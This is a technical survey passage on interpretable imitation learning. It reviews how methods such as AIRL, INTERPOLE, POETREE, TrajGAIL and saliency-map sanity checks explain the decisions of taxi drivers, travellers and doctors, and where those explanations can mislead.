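where $R$ is a network that training adjusts. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish the imitator from the expert, $D=0.5$ and so $R=\ln\pi(a|s)$. If the driver turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, $R$ is −0.36 for left and −1.20 for right, whereas GAIL's reward at this point is 0.69 for both. AIRL's reward therefore still ranks the driver's options. Taken as a whole, though, $R$ then contains the same information as the policy. AIRL tries to go further by splitting $R$ into an immediate reward for the action and terms that depend on how promising the current and next states are.

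The remaining distance to the destination had by far the largest Shapley values. Main roads and driving straight raised the reward, and turns lowered it. Left turns mattered more than right turns, which fits a city where people drive on the right and left turns usually take longer.

Zhao and Liang suggest that the destination features are important partly because of how AIRL is trained, not only because of drivers' preferences. AIRL learns by trial and error, and without these features its simulated cars often drove in loops and never arrived. Training the model without them raised the edit distance between predicted and real routes, where 0 is a perfect match, from 0.228 to 0.829. A simpler model called recursive logit, fitted to the same drivers, instead gave the greatest weight to whether a street was a "living street", a type that often has a low speed limit.

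The immediate reward also doesn't determine a driver's choice by itself. Zhao and Liang show a junction where the driver took the turn with the lower immediate reward, presumably because it led to a better route. Shapley values for the immediate reward would explain why the other turn scored higher, but not why the driver rejected it.

### A simpler copy of the policy

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, so that people can read the simple model instead. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one for an AIRL policy in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*. Their study is stronger than xGAIL in one basic respect, because they tested the network on people it hadn't been trained on.

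The data came from a Singapore travel survey with usable one-day reports from 21,936 people. The model divides the day into 96 steps of 15 minutes and chooses at each step whether the person is at home, at work, at school, elsewhere or travelling. The state includes the time, the current activity and its duration, the number of activities so far and the time since leaving home. The network also receives personal details such as age, income and gender.

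The surrogate is a multinomial logit model. It gives each activity $k$ a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, $b_k\cdot x$, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$P(k|x)=\frac{e^{b_k\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{b_j\cdot x}}.$$

The weights $b_k$ can be read directly. The Liang and colleagues version that performed best never received the recorded choices. It learned only from the probabilities that the AIRL network assigned to each activity. They let every model generate whole days for 4,387 people in the test set and counted how many steps matched the survey:

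| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Markov chain using only the time and current activity | 0.603 |
| Logit model trained on recorded choices | 0.750 |
| Behaviour cloning with a neural network | 0.773 |
| Logit surrogate trained on the AIRL network's probabilities | 0.775 |
| AIRL network | 0.804 |

The weights are easiest to understand as odds. Between 8 and 10 a.m., the weight is 1.029 for work and −1.307 for home. Between 6 and 8 p.m., it is −1.054 for work and 0.698 for home. For a traveller who could go to either place next, the odds of going to work rather than home are therefore $e^{2.336+1.752}$, or about 60, times as high in the morning as in the evening, if everything else is equal. By the same calculation, being a woman lowers these odds by 21%. Unlike importance maps, the weights give both the direction and the size of each effect on the surrogate's choices.

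Liang and colleagues refitted the surrogate on 100 random samples of the observations, and most weights kept the same sign in at least 95 of them. An exception was the weight of age for the action of staying at home, which was between −0.135 and 0.001. This procedure measures how stable the surrogate is for one trained AIRL network, but not how much the weights would change if the network were retrained from different random starting values.

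More seriously, both accuracies compare a model with the survey, so neither shows how closely the surrogate matches the network it is supposed to explain. Two models that match the survey at 80.4% and 77.5% of steps could agree with each other at anywhere from 58% to 97% of steps. A direct test would give both models the same states and compare their probabilities.

Even a surrogate that agreed closely with the network would leave out some of what the network had learned. Its weights are the same in every state, so it can't represent a rule such as "a long day at work makes going home more likely, but only in the evening" unless someone adds that combination as an input. The AIRL network's accuracy is 0.054 higher than that of the logit model trained on recorded choices. The surrogate recovers 0.025 of this, and its weights don't explain the remaining 0.029.

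## Imitation models that state a rule for each action

The readable surrogate of the travel model left part of the network's behaviour unexplained. Making the imitator itself readable avoids this gap, because people then read the same rule that produces the action. INTERPOLE and POETREE learn readable imitators of doctors' decisions. Neither uses GAIL, which has to run its partly trained imitator in the environment, and nobody can do that with patients. A third design keeps GAIL's adversarial training but replaces the discriminator with a logical formula.

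### INTERPOLE: beliefs and boundaries

In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) model a doctor's decision in two steps. The doctor forms a belief about the patient's condition, then chooses an action based on it. The researchers first presented this method, INTERPOLE, in 2021.

A belief $b$ gives a probability to each possible condition, such as normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. After action $a_t$ and test result $z_t$, the belief changes to

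$$b_{t+1}(s')\propto\sum_s b_t(s)\,T(s'|s,a_t)\,O(z_t|a_t,s').$$

Here $s$ is the patient's true condition, which the doctor can't observe. $T$ represents how the doctor thinks the illness develops, and $O$ represents how likely the doctor thinks each test result is in each condition. Either belief may be wrong.

Each action has a point $\mu_a$ in the space of beliefs, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose point is nearest:

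$$\pi(a|b)=\frac{e^{-\eta\lVert b-\mu_a\rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\eta\lVert b-\mu_{a'}\rVert^2}}.$$

A larger $\eta$ makes the choice less random. The decision boundary between two actions is the line of beliefs equally far from both points.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the point for ordering an MRI scan represents certainty of mild impairment, and the point for not ordering one is halfway between normal functioning and dementia. With $\eta=1$, the probability of a scan is then $1/(1+e^{1.5-3m})$, where $m$ is the doctor's probability of mild impairment. It is 0.65 at $m=0.7$ and 0.35 at $m=0.3$, and the boundary between the two actions is at $m=0.5$. If the doctor ordered a particular scan, it was probably because mild impairment seemed more likely than not.

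Hüyük and colleagues fitted INTERPOLE to records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). After filtering, the records covered 1,626 patients, typically with three visits six months apart. At each visit, the doctor decided whether to order an MRI scan. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the fitted policy strongly favoured ordering one. After a scan at the third visit, the doctor's modelled belief that the patient was impaired rose close to certainty. The researchers say the doctor could have reached that belief 12 months earlier.

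They found this pattern of late diagnosis in 6.5% of patients. They also classed 19% of scans as possibly unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the belief much. Both figures use the fitted policy and beliefs as the standard. The model has only part of the information about each case, so a patient whose pacemaker ruled out an early scan could count as diagnosed late.

The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well the model predicts scans. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a scan to a random visit with a scan than to a random visit without one, so guessing scores 0.5. INTERPOLE scored 0.60 and a recurrent neural network scored 0.61, so making the model readable reduced accuracy very little in this comparison. Neither model predicted the scans well, so the boundary accounts for only a small part of the doctors' choices.

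### One decision, two possible beliefs

A simulated doctor allowed a better evaluation because the researchers knew what the doctor believed. The doctor tests a patient repeatedly before deciding whether the patient is healthy. The test misses the disease in 40% of sick patients and gives a false alarm in 40% of healthy ones, but the doctor believes it misses the disease in only 20% of sick patients.

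Starting from even odds, the doctor tends to declare the patient healthy after two negative results. With the error rate the doctor wrongly assumes, the odds of health are $(0.6/0.2)^2=9$ to 1, or 90%. With the true error rate, they are $(0.6/0.4)^2=2.25$ to 1, or 69%. INTERPOLE correctly inferred that the doctor waits for about 90% confidence. A method that first estimated the test's real error rates put the threshold at about 70%, although it reproduced much the same behaviour.

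In this experiment, Hüyük and colleagues gave INTERPOLE the doctor's starting belief, $T$, and $\eta$, because in training the starting belief and the believed error rates could compensate for each other. For example, a doctor who knows the true error rates but starts 80% sure the patient is healthy also reaches 90% after two negative results, since $4\times2.25=9$. Nobody can supply a real doctor's starting belief in this way. The researchers write that INTERPOLE describes how an agent effectively behaves, and they do not claim that it identifies the agent's real intentions.

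They also surveyed nine clinicians. All nine chose a triangle showing how the belief moved rather than tables of results and actions, and seven chose decision boundaries rather than a reward function. But each question stated a hypothesis and asked which format expressed it most readily, so the survey tested whether the explanations were clear, not whether they were true.

One clinician liked the triangle but rejected the hypothesis it illustrated, that an MRI scan had made the patient's impairment apparent. The clinician said that worsening scores on a dementia rating had revealed the impairment, and that guidelines recommend MRI to rule out other causes, such as ones that need surgery. The triangle has no corner for other causes, so INTERPOLE could not have produced this reason for the scan, however well it fitted the data.

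### The "orthogonal notion" criticism of InfoGAIL

Hüyük and colleagues write that InfoGAIL offers an "orthogonal notion" of interpretability, because it clusters similar demonstrations to explain variation in behaviour. They aim instead to identify the factors behind individual actions. Their description of InfoGAIL is fair, since its latent codes don't show what in the situation prompted an action.

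Variation between experts is still a question. *Explaining by Imitating* opens with differences in medical practice between regions and institutions, but INTERPOLE fits one policy to all the doctors in a dataset. In one of the paper's examples, the belief about a healthy patient stays near the decision boundary at most visits, and the patient gets a scan at about half of them.

Suppose half the doctors always scan such patients and the other half never do. INTERPOLE would place the patients on the boundary, as if every doctor were undecided. A latent code could separate the two groups if the recordings contained several decisions by each doctor. Fitting a separate boundary for each group would then explain both the difference between doctors and the individual decision.

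### POETREE: a tree that adapts to the patient

Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, object that INTERPOLE leaves the path from observations to beliefs obscure. Their model is a decision tree that works directly on observations. At each branching point, the probability of going right is

$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability and $x$ contains the new observations and a summary of the patient's history. Each leaf at the end of a path gives a probability for every action. It also outputs the history summary for the next visit and a prediction of the patient's next observations. Training grows the tree by splitting leaves and keeps a split only if it improves performance on held-out data.

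On the ADNI records, the tree predicts different actions for two typical patients. It predicts another scan for the first, who has a questionable dementia rating and a small hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. It predicts no scan for the second because the dementia rating is severe. Pace and colleagues add that the doctor would learn nothing new from scanning the second patient, but this reason comes from clinical guidelines, not from the tree.

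The tree that people read is also simpler than the trained tree, so the two can give different results, as a surrogate and its network can. Pace and colleagues fold the history into the constant $b$, then keep only the observation with the largest weight at each branching point. For example, a trained tree might go right when $1.0z_1+0.8z_2-1.2>0$. A patient with $z_1=z_2=1$ goes right, because the sum is 0.6. The simplified rule is $z_1>1.2$, which sends the same patient left. This simplification lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 74.7% on ADNI, and from 79.9% to 75.9% on antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care.

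A patient's history moves the rule's threshold. If the history adds 0.3 to the constant, the simplified rule becomes $z_1>0.9$, and the patient now goes right. A reader can see the new threshold, but the history summary behind it is a list of eight unnamed numbers. The clinicians who reviewed POETREE found this part hard to interpret.

Five clinicians scored how well they could understand each model's decisions, out of ten. The AUROC is for predicting ADNI scans:

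| Model | Clinicians' score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The clinicians found the tree without history easiest to understand, but it predicted scans little better than guessing. POETREE's 0.62 is for the full tree, while the clinicians scored the simplified one, which reached about 0.59. INTERPOLE's 0.44 is worse than guessing and far below the 0.60 in its own paper, so its results seem to depend heavily on how it is trained.

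Pace and colleagues also simulated a doctor who treats anyone with a positive test in the last three time steps. POETREE scored 0.99 on this task. INTERPOLE, which has to express the history as a belief about the illness, scored 0.84.

### The cost in accuracy

Both papers report that their readable models predict about as well as a recurrent network. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023) trained better networks in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*. Their recurrent network scored 0.72 on ADNI, where even plain logistic regression scored 0.66. On antibiotic prescriptions it scored 0.83, compared with 0.68 for POETREE and 0.65 for INTERPOLE. The comparison isn't exact, because they took the POETREE and INTERPOLE figures from earlier papers and dropped one of the eight measurements from the antibiotic data, but the 0.15 gap between their network and POETREE is large.

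Their own method, CPR, uses a neural network to read the patient's history and output the weights of a logistic regression for the current visit. It scored 0.72 and 0.82, almost as high as the black-box network. For each decision, the weights show how much the patient's temperature or blood pressure raised the odds of antibiotics. In its basic version, however, CPR doesn't show why the network produced those weights. The weights varied mainly with whether the patient had received antibiotics at the previous step, which suggests that doctors tended to continue a treatment they had already started.

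*How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to readable models. It compares models on four medical tasks, including Alzheimer's scans and sepsis treatment. On average, the readable models, which included recurrent trees like POETREE's, matched the black-box ones. Simple models that ignored the patient's history did substantially worse, but adding a few recent and summary values made them competitive. The study didn't measure how well people understood any of the models.

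### A formula for the task

*Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the discriminator, rather than the policy, readable. The discriminator is a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how measurements change over time. The formula $\Diamond_{[2,14]}(d<1.5)$ means that the distance $d$ falls below 1.5 at some point between steps 2 and 14, and $\Box_{[2,14]}(d<1.5)$ means that it stays below 1.5 throughout.

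Each formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive when a run satisfies the formula and grows as the run satisfies it by a wider margin. Training alternates between two networks:

1. Fit a formula that the expert's demonstrations satisfy and the failed runs violate.
2. Train a controller to maximise the formula's average robustness.
3. Add the controller's runs to the failed runs and return to step 1.

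Training stops when no formula can separate the controller's runs from the expert's. The formula still has to exclude all the earlier failures, because they stay in the data, whereas GAIL's discriminator becomes uninformative once the imitator matches the expert.

In the first experiment, 300 demonstrations showed a simulated robot going to region A or B and then to region C, always avoiding an obstacle. After four rounds, the formula was

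$$\big(\Diamond_{[2,14]}(d_A<1.5)\lor\Diamond_{[4,12]}(d_B<0.86)\big)\land\Diamond_{[12,20]}(d_C<0.69),$$

where $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ are distances to the centres of the regions, $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Suppose a robot comes within 0.60 of B's centre at step 8 and within 0.50 of C's at step 18, but never within 3 of A's. Its margin is 0.26 for B and 0.19 for C. Both visits are necessary, so the robustness is the smaller margin, 0.19, and the run satisfies the formula.

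The formula gets the order of the visits right but leaves out the obstacle. The robot in the example could drive straight through it and still have a robustness of 0.19. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula could separate the runs without referring to the obstacle, and training favours short formulas. The controller also always went to B, although the experts used both A and B. The formula allows either region, but the training doesn't reward the controller for variety, as InfoGAIL does through its latent code.

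The second experiment used 800 simulated drives toward a crossing. The car can't detect whether a pedestrian is there, but it can detect another car ahead in the next lane. The learned formula has two alternatives. If the other car keeps moving, the imitator must keep moving too. If the other car slows down, the imitator must stop at some point between steps 20 and 57. In both cases, the imitator's speed must stay below 5.55 between steps 24 and 46.

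The formula describes the task but doesn't explain a particular action. It doesn't determine whether the car should brake at step 35 or step 40, or even require it to brake after the other car does. A recurrent network chooses the acceleration at each step, and its calculation is as hard to interpret as any other imitator's. A tree or a decision boundary gives a condition for each action but not a goal for the whole sequence.

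The speed limit of 5.55 may not be the expert's rule either. After the first round, the controller drove too fast and stopped well ahead of the other car. Later rounds added the limit to exclude such runs. If the controller had failed differently, the formula might have contained a different condition.

People can edit the formula directly, which they can't do with an ordinary discriminator. Liu and colleagues added a speed limit of 4 for a stretch of roadworks and retrained the controller, which then obeyed the limit. They don't report testing whether users understand the formulas.

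### Whether a readable rule is the expert's rule

INTERPOLE and POETREE fit the ADNI records about equally well in their own papers, but they can give different explanations for the same patients. POETREE's tree predicts no further scans once a patient has severe dementia, while the INTERPOLE boundary that Pace and colleagues fitted doesn't show this reduction. INTERPOLE can represent the reduction with one boundary. In the invented example above, scans are likely only when the doctor suspects mild impairment, and normal functioning and dementia are both on the other side of the line. The disagreement must therefore come from the fitting and not, as Pace and colleagues argue, from INTERPOLE needing a "no scan" region in two separate places. Matsson and colleagues likewise found that models with similar average accuracy made different kinds of error at different stages of treatment.

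Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, trained readable decision trees to imitate two expert programs whose rules they had written themselves. Both programs drove simulated cars. One was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves, and the other used a feedback calculation that no finite tree can match exactly. The trained trees imitated both with an average accuracy above 90%, even after heavy pruning. For the feedback program, accuracy levelled off at around 97.5%. A readable tree with 95% accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the expert used a tree.

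Testing the rule in new situations can expose some errors. Trees that Bewley and colleagues trained on one small track did poorly on other tracks. Trees also did badly when their inputs described nearby cars but not junctions. A hospital could test a tree on decisions by doctors from another region, although a wrong rule might still pass if the same measurements were correlated there.

Much recent work fits readable policies to neural networks instead of people. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree to copy a network that controls a power grid. They compared the tree directly with the network, which the travel study did not do with its copy and original, and found that the tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. The tree has 100 leaves and a depth of 18, so explaining one action can take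 up to 18 conditions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shortens such trees by removing branches, and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree as the starting point for explaining an agent's behaviour.

*SPOT* (2025) argues against copying, because the best readable policy may behave differently from the best black-box one, and proposes training the tree directly for reward. This makes sense if the goal is a good controller, but the resulting tree explains how to do the task well rather than why a particular expert acted as they did.

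Another approach is to ask the demonstrator for part of the rule. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people without technical training teach a racing agent through instructions and demonstrations. The instructions determine the structure of the policy, the demonstrations set its parameters, and the user can review the resulting strategy. In a study with 34 participants, this approach produced more robust driving than an ordinary imitation method without making the system harder to use. The study compared the agents' driving and the system's usability, so it leaves open whether the agent's rule matched the participant's own. The two could differ if, for example, someone told the agent to slow down near a bend but, when driving, responded to how sharp the bend looked.

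## When an explanation of the imitator holds for the expert

Suppose an importance map shows that the taxi network chose northeast because of the pickups near Longhua Market. To conclude that the driver went northeast for the same reason, one needs three links to hold in that state:

1. The imitator gives each action about the same probability as the driver does (a behavioural match).
2. The network's output really depends on those pickups (a faithful explanation).
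3. The driver's choice depends on them too (a shared dependence).

Without a behavioural match, the explanation is about a choice the driver might never make, and an unfaithful explanation is wrong even about the network. Shared dependence is the hardest condition to check. If the driver goes north for the football crowd but the network goes north because of the traffic, the network can pass every test of its behaviour and importance map, and the explanation will still be wrong about the driver.

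The table lists the evidence that each paper offers for each link.

| Method | Behavioural match | Faithful explanation | Shared dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | Whole paths | Path changes with the code | Codes agree with a human's two ways of overtaking |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | Speed and position over 30 seconds | Driving changes with the code | Codes partly agree with known simulated styles |
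| Directed-Info GAIL | Task scores | Drawing order changes with the codes | None |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | Behaviour under each code | Behaviour changes with the code | Codes agree with known behaviours |
| Triple-GAIL | Distance, collisions and games won | Win rate changes with the label | Selector's labels agree with the experts' |
| xGAIL | None | Covering top-scored regions, on generated maps | None |
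| Surrogate of the travel model | Days of people outside the training data | Accuracy on the survey only | None |
| INTERPOLE | Predicted scans | Holds by design | Simulated doctor with known beliefs |
| POETREE | Predicted scans and prescriptions | Full tree by design, simplified tree by accuracy only | Simulated doctor, scored on predictions only |

Most entries in the last column are weaker than they look. If a latent code matches a driver's style, the imitator and the driver vary in the same way, but they may brake for different reasons. INTERPOLE has the most direct evidence, although its doctor was simulated and the researchers supplied the doctor's starting belief.

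### What a perfect match determines

GAIL tries to match the expert's state-action distribution, so it matters how much that distribution reveals about the policy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove the result that GAIL relies on here. Write $P(s|s',a')$ for the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to state $s$. Every state-action distribution satisfies a bookkeeping rule:

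$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s|s',a').$$

For each state, $\rho$ summed over actions equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. The theorem states that any non-negative $\rho$ that obeys this rule is the distribution of the policy $\pi(a|s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. Conversely, if a policy depends only on the current state and has the distribution $\rho$, this fraction recovers that policy.

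The main step is to show that one policy can't have two distributions. Fix the policy, and suppose that $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ both fit it. Their difference $\delta$ satisfies

$$\delta(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\delta(s',a')\,P(s|s',a')\,\pi(a|s).$$

For each earlier pair $(s',a')$, the weights $P(s|s',a')\,\pi(a|s)$ sum to 1, so the total size of $\delta$ is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the total must be zero, and the two distributions are the same.

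A perfect match thus fixes the probability of every action, but only in the states the expert visits. Even in those states, it doesn't reveal the expert's reasons for acting, because the theorem treats each state as a single item rather than a set of features. The proof would be the same if the states "many pickups, long waits" and "few pickups, short waits" were numbered 1 and 2.

Real training only approximates the match, and the overall distance can be small even when the error in one state is large. Suppose a state accounts for a thousandth of the driver's distribution. The driver always goes south there and the imitator always goes north, but they agree everywhere else. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then about 0.0014, on a scale that runs to 1.39. An explanation of the imitator's choice in that state would explain the opposite of what the driver does.

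### Taxi decisions that depend on earlier ones

The theorem recovers the expert's policy only if the expert acts on the current state alone. Syed and colleagues also show that a person who picks one of several policies at random and then keeps to it has the same distribution as a single policy with no memory. The theorem therefore doesn't recover that person's policy, or the policy of a driver who relies on memory.

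Suppose a driver reaches a crossroads from the south half the time and from the north half the time. The driver goes straight on nine times in ten and turns back otherwise. The state contains the location but not the direction of travel. A policy that matches the driver's state-action distribution exactly goes north with probability 0.5 whichever direction it arrived from, so it turns back half the time.

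In *TrajGAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues found evidence that taxi drivers do behave like this, using the same Shenzhen recordings as xGAIL. When one driver visited one cell at 10 a.m., the probabilities of the next direction varied greatly with where the driver had come from. Their imitator therefore uses a policy $\pi(a_t|s_t,h_{t-1})$, where the history $h_{t-1}$ contains all the earlier states and actions of the search. Both the policy and the discriminator process the history with a transformer, a network that can weigh every earlier step when it computes the next output.

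In tests on 50 randomly chosen drivers, an average of 76.68% of TrajGAIL's route coincided with the driver's. The paper reports this as 46.61% above plain GAIL, the weakest method. If that difference is in percentage points, as it is in the paper's public transport results, plain GAIL averaged about 30%.

TrajGAIL and plain GAIL also differ in network design, so the gap between them may not be due to memory alone. A cleaner comparison kept plain GAIL's network design and added the last $\ell$ steps to the state, for $\ell$ from 1 to 45. Route sharing and the probability given to held-out journeys both increased with $\ell$, and the imitated searches came closer to the real ones in length. The average search lasted about 11 steps, or 55 minutes. Memory mattered less on bus and underground trips, which average only 1.1 transfers. Route sharing there was 64.58% for plain GAIL and 76.25% for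 TrajGAIL.

Zhang and colleagues show that drivers' history predicts their next decision, and conclude that their decisions depend on all their previous steps. But history can also stand in for something the state leaves out. For example, a driver who has been moving steadily west may be heading home, in which case the destination determines the next turn rather than the memory of earlier cells.

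Either way, this casts doubt on xGAIL's behavioural match, because its policy network receives a map and no history. Its map is larger than the one in these tests, so the 30% may not apply. But SpatialRISE can attribute a decision only to the traffic features it scores. If the driver went northeast mainly because the cab had just come from the southwest, no cell on the map can show that.

The TrajGAIL paper may also explain why xGAIL's network has ten outputs for nine actions. TrajGAIL counts ending the search as a tenth action.

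### Importance maps from untrained networks

One way to test whether an importance map is faithful is to cover the top-scored regions, as Pan and colleagues did. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) propose a more basic requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (a saliency map is an importance map for an image). If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned.

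They tested this in two ways. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network did no better than chance on new images, so a map that looked the same for both it and the properly trained network could not be explaining how images relate to labels.

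Plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive contributions as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that finds outlines in a picture.

Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradient over a series of faded copies of the image, still showed a bird's outline after several layers were randomized, so a person looking at the maps could easily have missed the change. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when the scores kept their signs, but not when only their absolute values were compared.

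The methods that Adebayo and colleagues describe don't include RISE, and Pan and colleagues report no such test of SpatialRISE. One is worth running because the outlines of SpatialRISE's regions would stay the same however the weights changed, and rescaled colours could make even an untrained network's map look convincing.

Passing the random-weights test is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about what the network uses. Failing is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. The paper trained networks to name only one of two objects in a picture, such as a shape and a digit. On this task guided backpropagation passed, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. The design is useful beyond this dispute because the researchers knew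 which part of the picture should matter.

### A tunnel in Breakout

An importance map can describe a network accurately even when a person's interpretation of the map is false. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. Importance maps of trained agents often highlight this tunnel, and people have taken this as a sign that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

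Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the claim that the agent aims at tunnels by changing the game. They mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side, and in another version mirrored the ball and paddle as well. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have treated the new tunnel like the old one, but the bright patch did not move with it. The original patch may well have shown correctly that the output depended on those pixels, but it was not enough evidence that the agent was responding to a tunnel.

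In this test, Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and had the game render the resulting picture. Masking instead blurs or covers pixels, which produces a picture that the game could never display. They also insist on stating in advance what would count against a claim. In their format, the tunnel claim is that the bricks are important, *therefore* the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, *resulting in* it moving the paddle to hit the ball there.

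Few researchers had done anything like this. Atrey and colleagues went through 90 papers and collected 46 claims that their authors had made about agents from importance maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three had any further evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

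xGAIL's first finding fits their format well. If the network goes northeast because the pickups are there, then moving the pickups to the northwest of the map, along with whatever normally accompanies them, should make it turn northwest. If it keeps going northeast, it has learned something about that corner of Shenzhen. The tunnel experiment used agents trained for reward rather than imitators, but the test does not depend on how the agent learned.

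### Two imitators with reversed importance scores

Even when an imitator matches the expert perfectly and a feature-importance map is faithful to the imitator, the map can highlight a feature that the expert doesn't use. Suppose that in the recordings from one location, pickups and waiting times to the northeast are either both high or both zero. The driver goes northeast with probability 0.9 when they are high and 0.1 when they are zero.

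Imitator A uses only pickups and imitator B uses only waiting times. On every recorded map, both give the same probabilities as the driver. They also have the same state-action distribution, so GAIL's discriminator can't distinguish them.

Now explain the choice of northeast on a busy map by covering each feature half the time and replacing it with zero:

| Pickups | Waiting time | A's probability of northeast | B's probability of northeast |
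|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kept | Covered | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Covered | Kept | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Covered | Covered | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After the average of 0.5 is subtracted, the RISE scores for A are 0.4 for pickups and 0 for waiting time, and those for B are 0 and 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.8 and 0 for A, and 0 and 0.8 for B. An imitator that used both features equally would give each a Shapley value of 0.4. Each of these explanations is faithful to its imitator, but at most one of them describes the driver.

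A and B differ only in the two middle rows, where one feature is high and the other is zero. No driver ever faced those maps, so the recordings can't show which imitator is right.

xGAIL's data could come close to perfect correlation. If its maps show historical averages, the time and day determine every traffic value at a given location. If a driver goes northeast for dinner at seven every evening, a network could imitate that driver by recognising seven o'clock from the traffic in almost any cell. The same network has to work at other locations, which rules out some of these shortcuts but not all.

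### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied what happens when an imitator relies on the wrong member of a correlated pair. They illustrate it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road it fails, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. Hiding the dashboard would make it drive better.

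In their experiments, they added a similar clue, the expert's previous action, to the state in MountainCar (a car that has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper and three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. The comparison policies received random noise instead, or the unaltered picture. With the clue, behaviour cloning needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison policies, or never did. All the policies had near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policy with the clue predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the policy without it, but played worse.

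Predicting held-out actions is a good test of the behavioural match in the states the expert visits, but it doesn't show which features the imitator uses. De Haan and colleagues cite another team's driving experiment with the same pattern. Giving the imitator the car's past positions improved its predictions on recorded driving, but its average distance fell from 269 to 145 and its collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

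Statistics on the recordings can't separate causes from clues here. In MountainCar, the two features that determined the expert's action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it, and the planted clue shared 0.65. A standard causal discovery method measures how much information each feature adds about the action once the previous state and action are known. The three features added 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the method would have rejected them all. The previous state and action almost determine the current state, which leaves the true causes little to add. Taxi maps made of historical averages would have the same problem.

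### Finding the causes by experiment

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose begins with one network that can act on any subset of the features. During training, a random list $G$ of ones and zeros hides some features, and the network receives both the remaining features and the list:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big).$$

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible lists, each with its own policy. The network is trained with some features hidden, so it has learned how to respond when they are missing, which may not be true of xGAIL's network. Experiments then select the right list in one of two ways.

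One way to find the true causes is to run the policies and compare their total rewards. Suppose the car's policies earn 90 when they use only the pedestrian, 10 with only the brake light, 30 with both and 0 with neither (the numbers are invented). Using the pedestrian raises the average reward from 5 to 60, while using the light lowers it from 45 to 20, so a linear fit to the rewards keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. On MountainCar and Hopper, this procedure found the true causes within tens of runs. It also clearly improved play in all three Atari games, where a second network first had to compress the picture into 30 or 50 numbers.

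The other way is to collect the states in which the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. For imitators A and B, such a state would be a map with many pickups and short waits. This method also identified the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. It didn't help on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor guide to the score.

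For explaining an expert, though, agreement is a better guide than reward. Reward shows which features help with the task, which are the expert's reasons only if the expert is good at it. The experts here were programs trained for that same reward. If a taxi driver avoids the station because of an old quarrel there, a search for the highest income would drop the feature that explains the driver's route.

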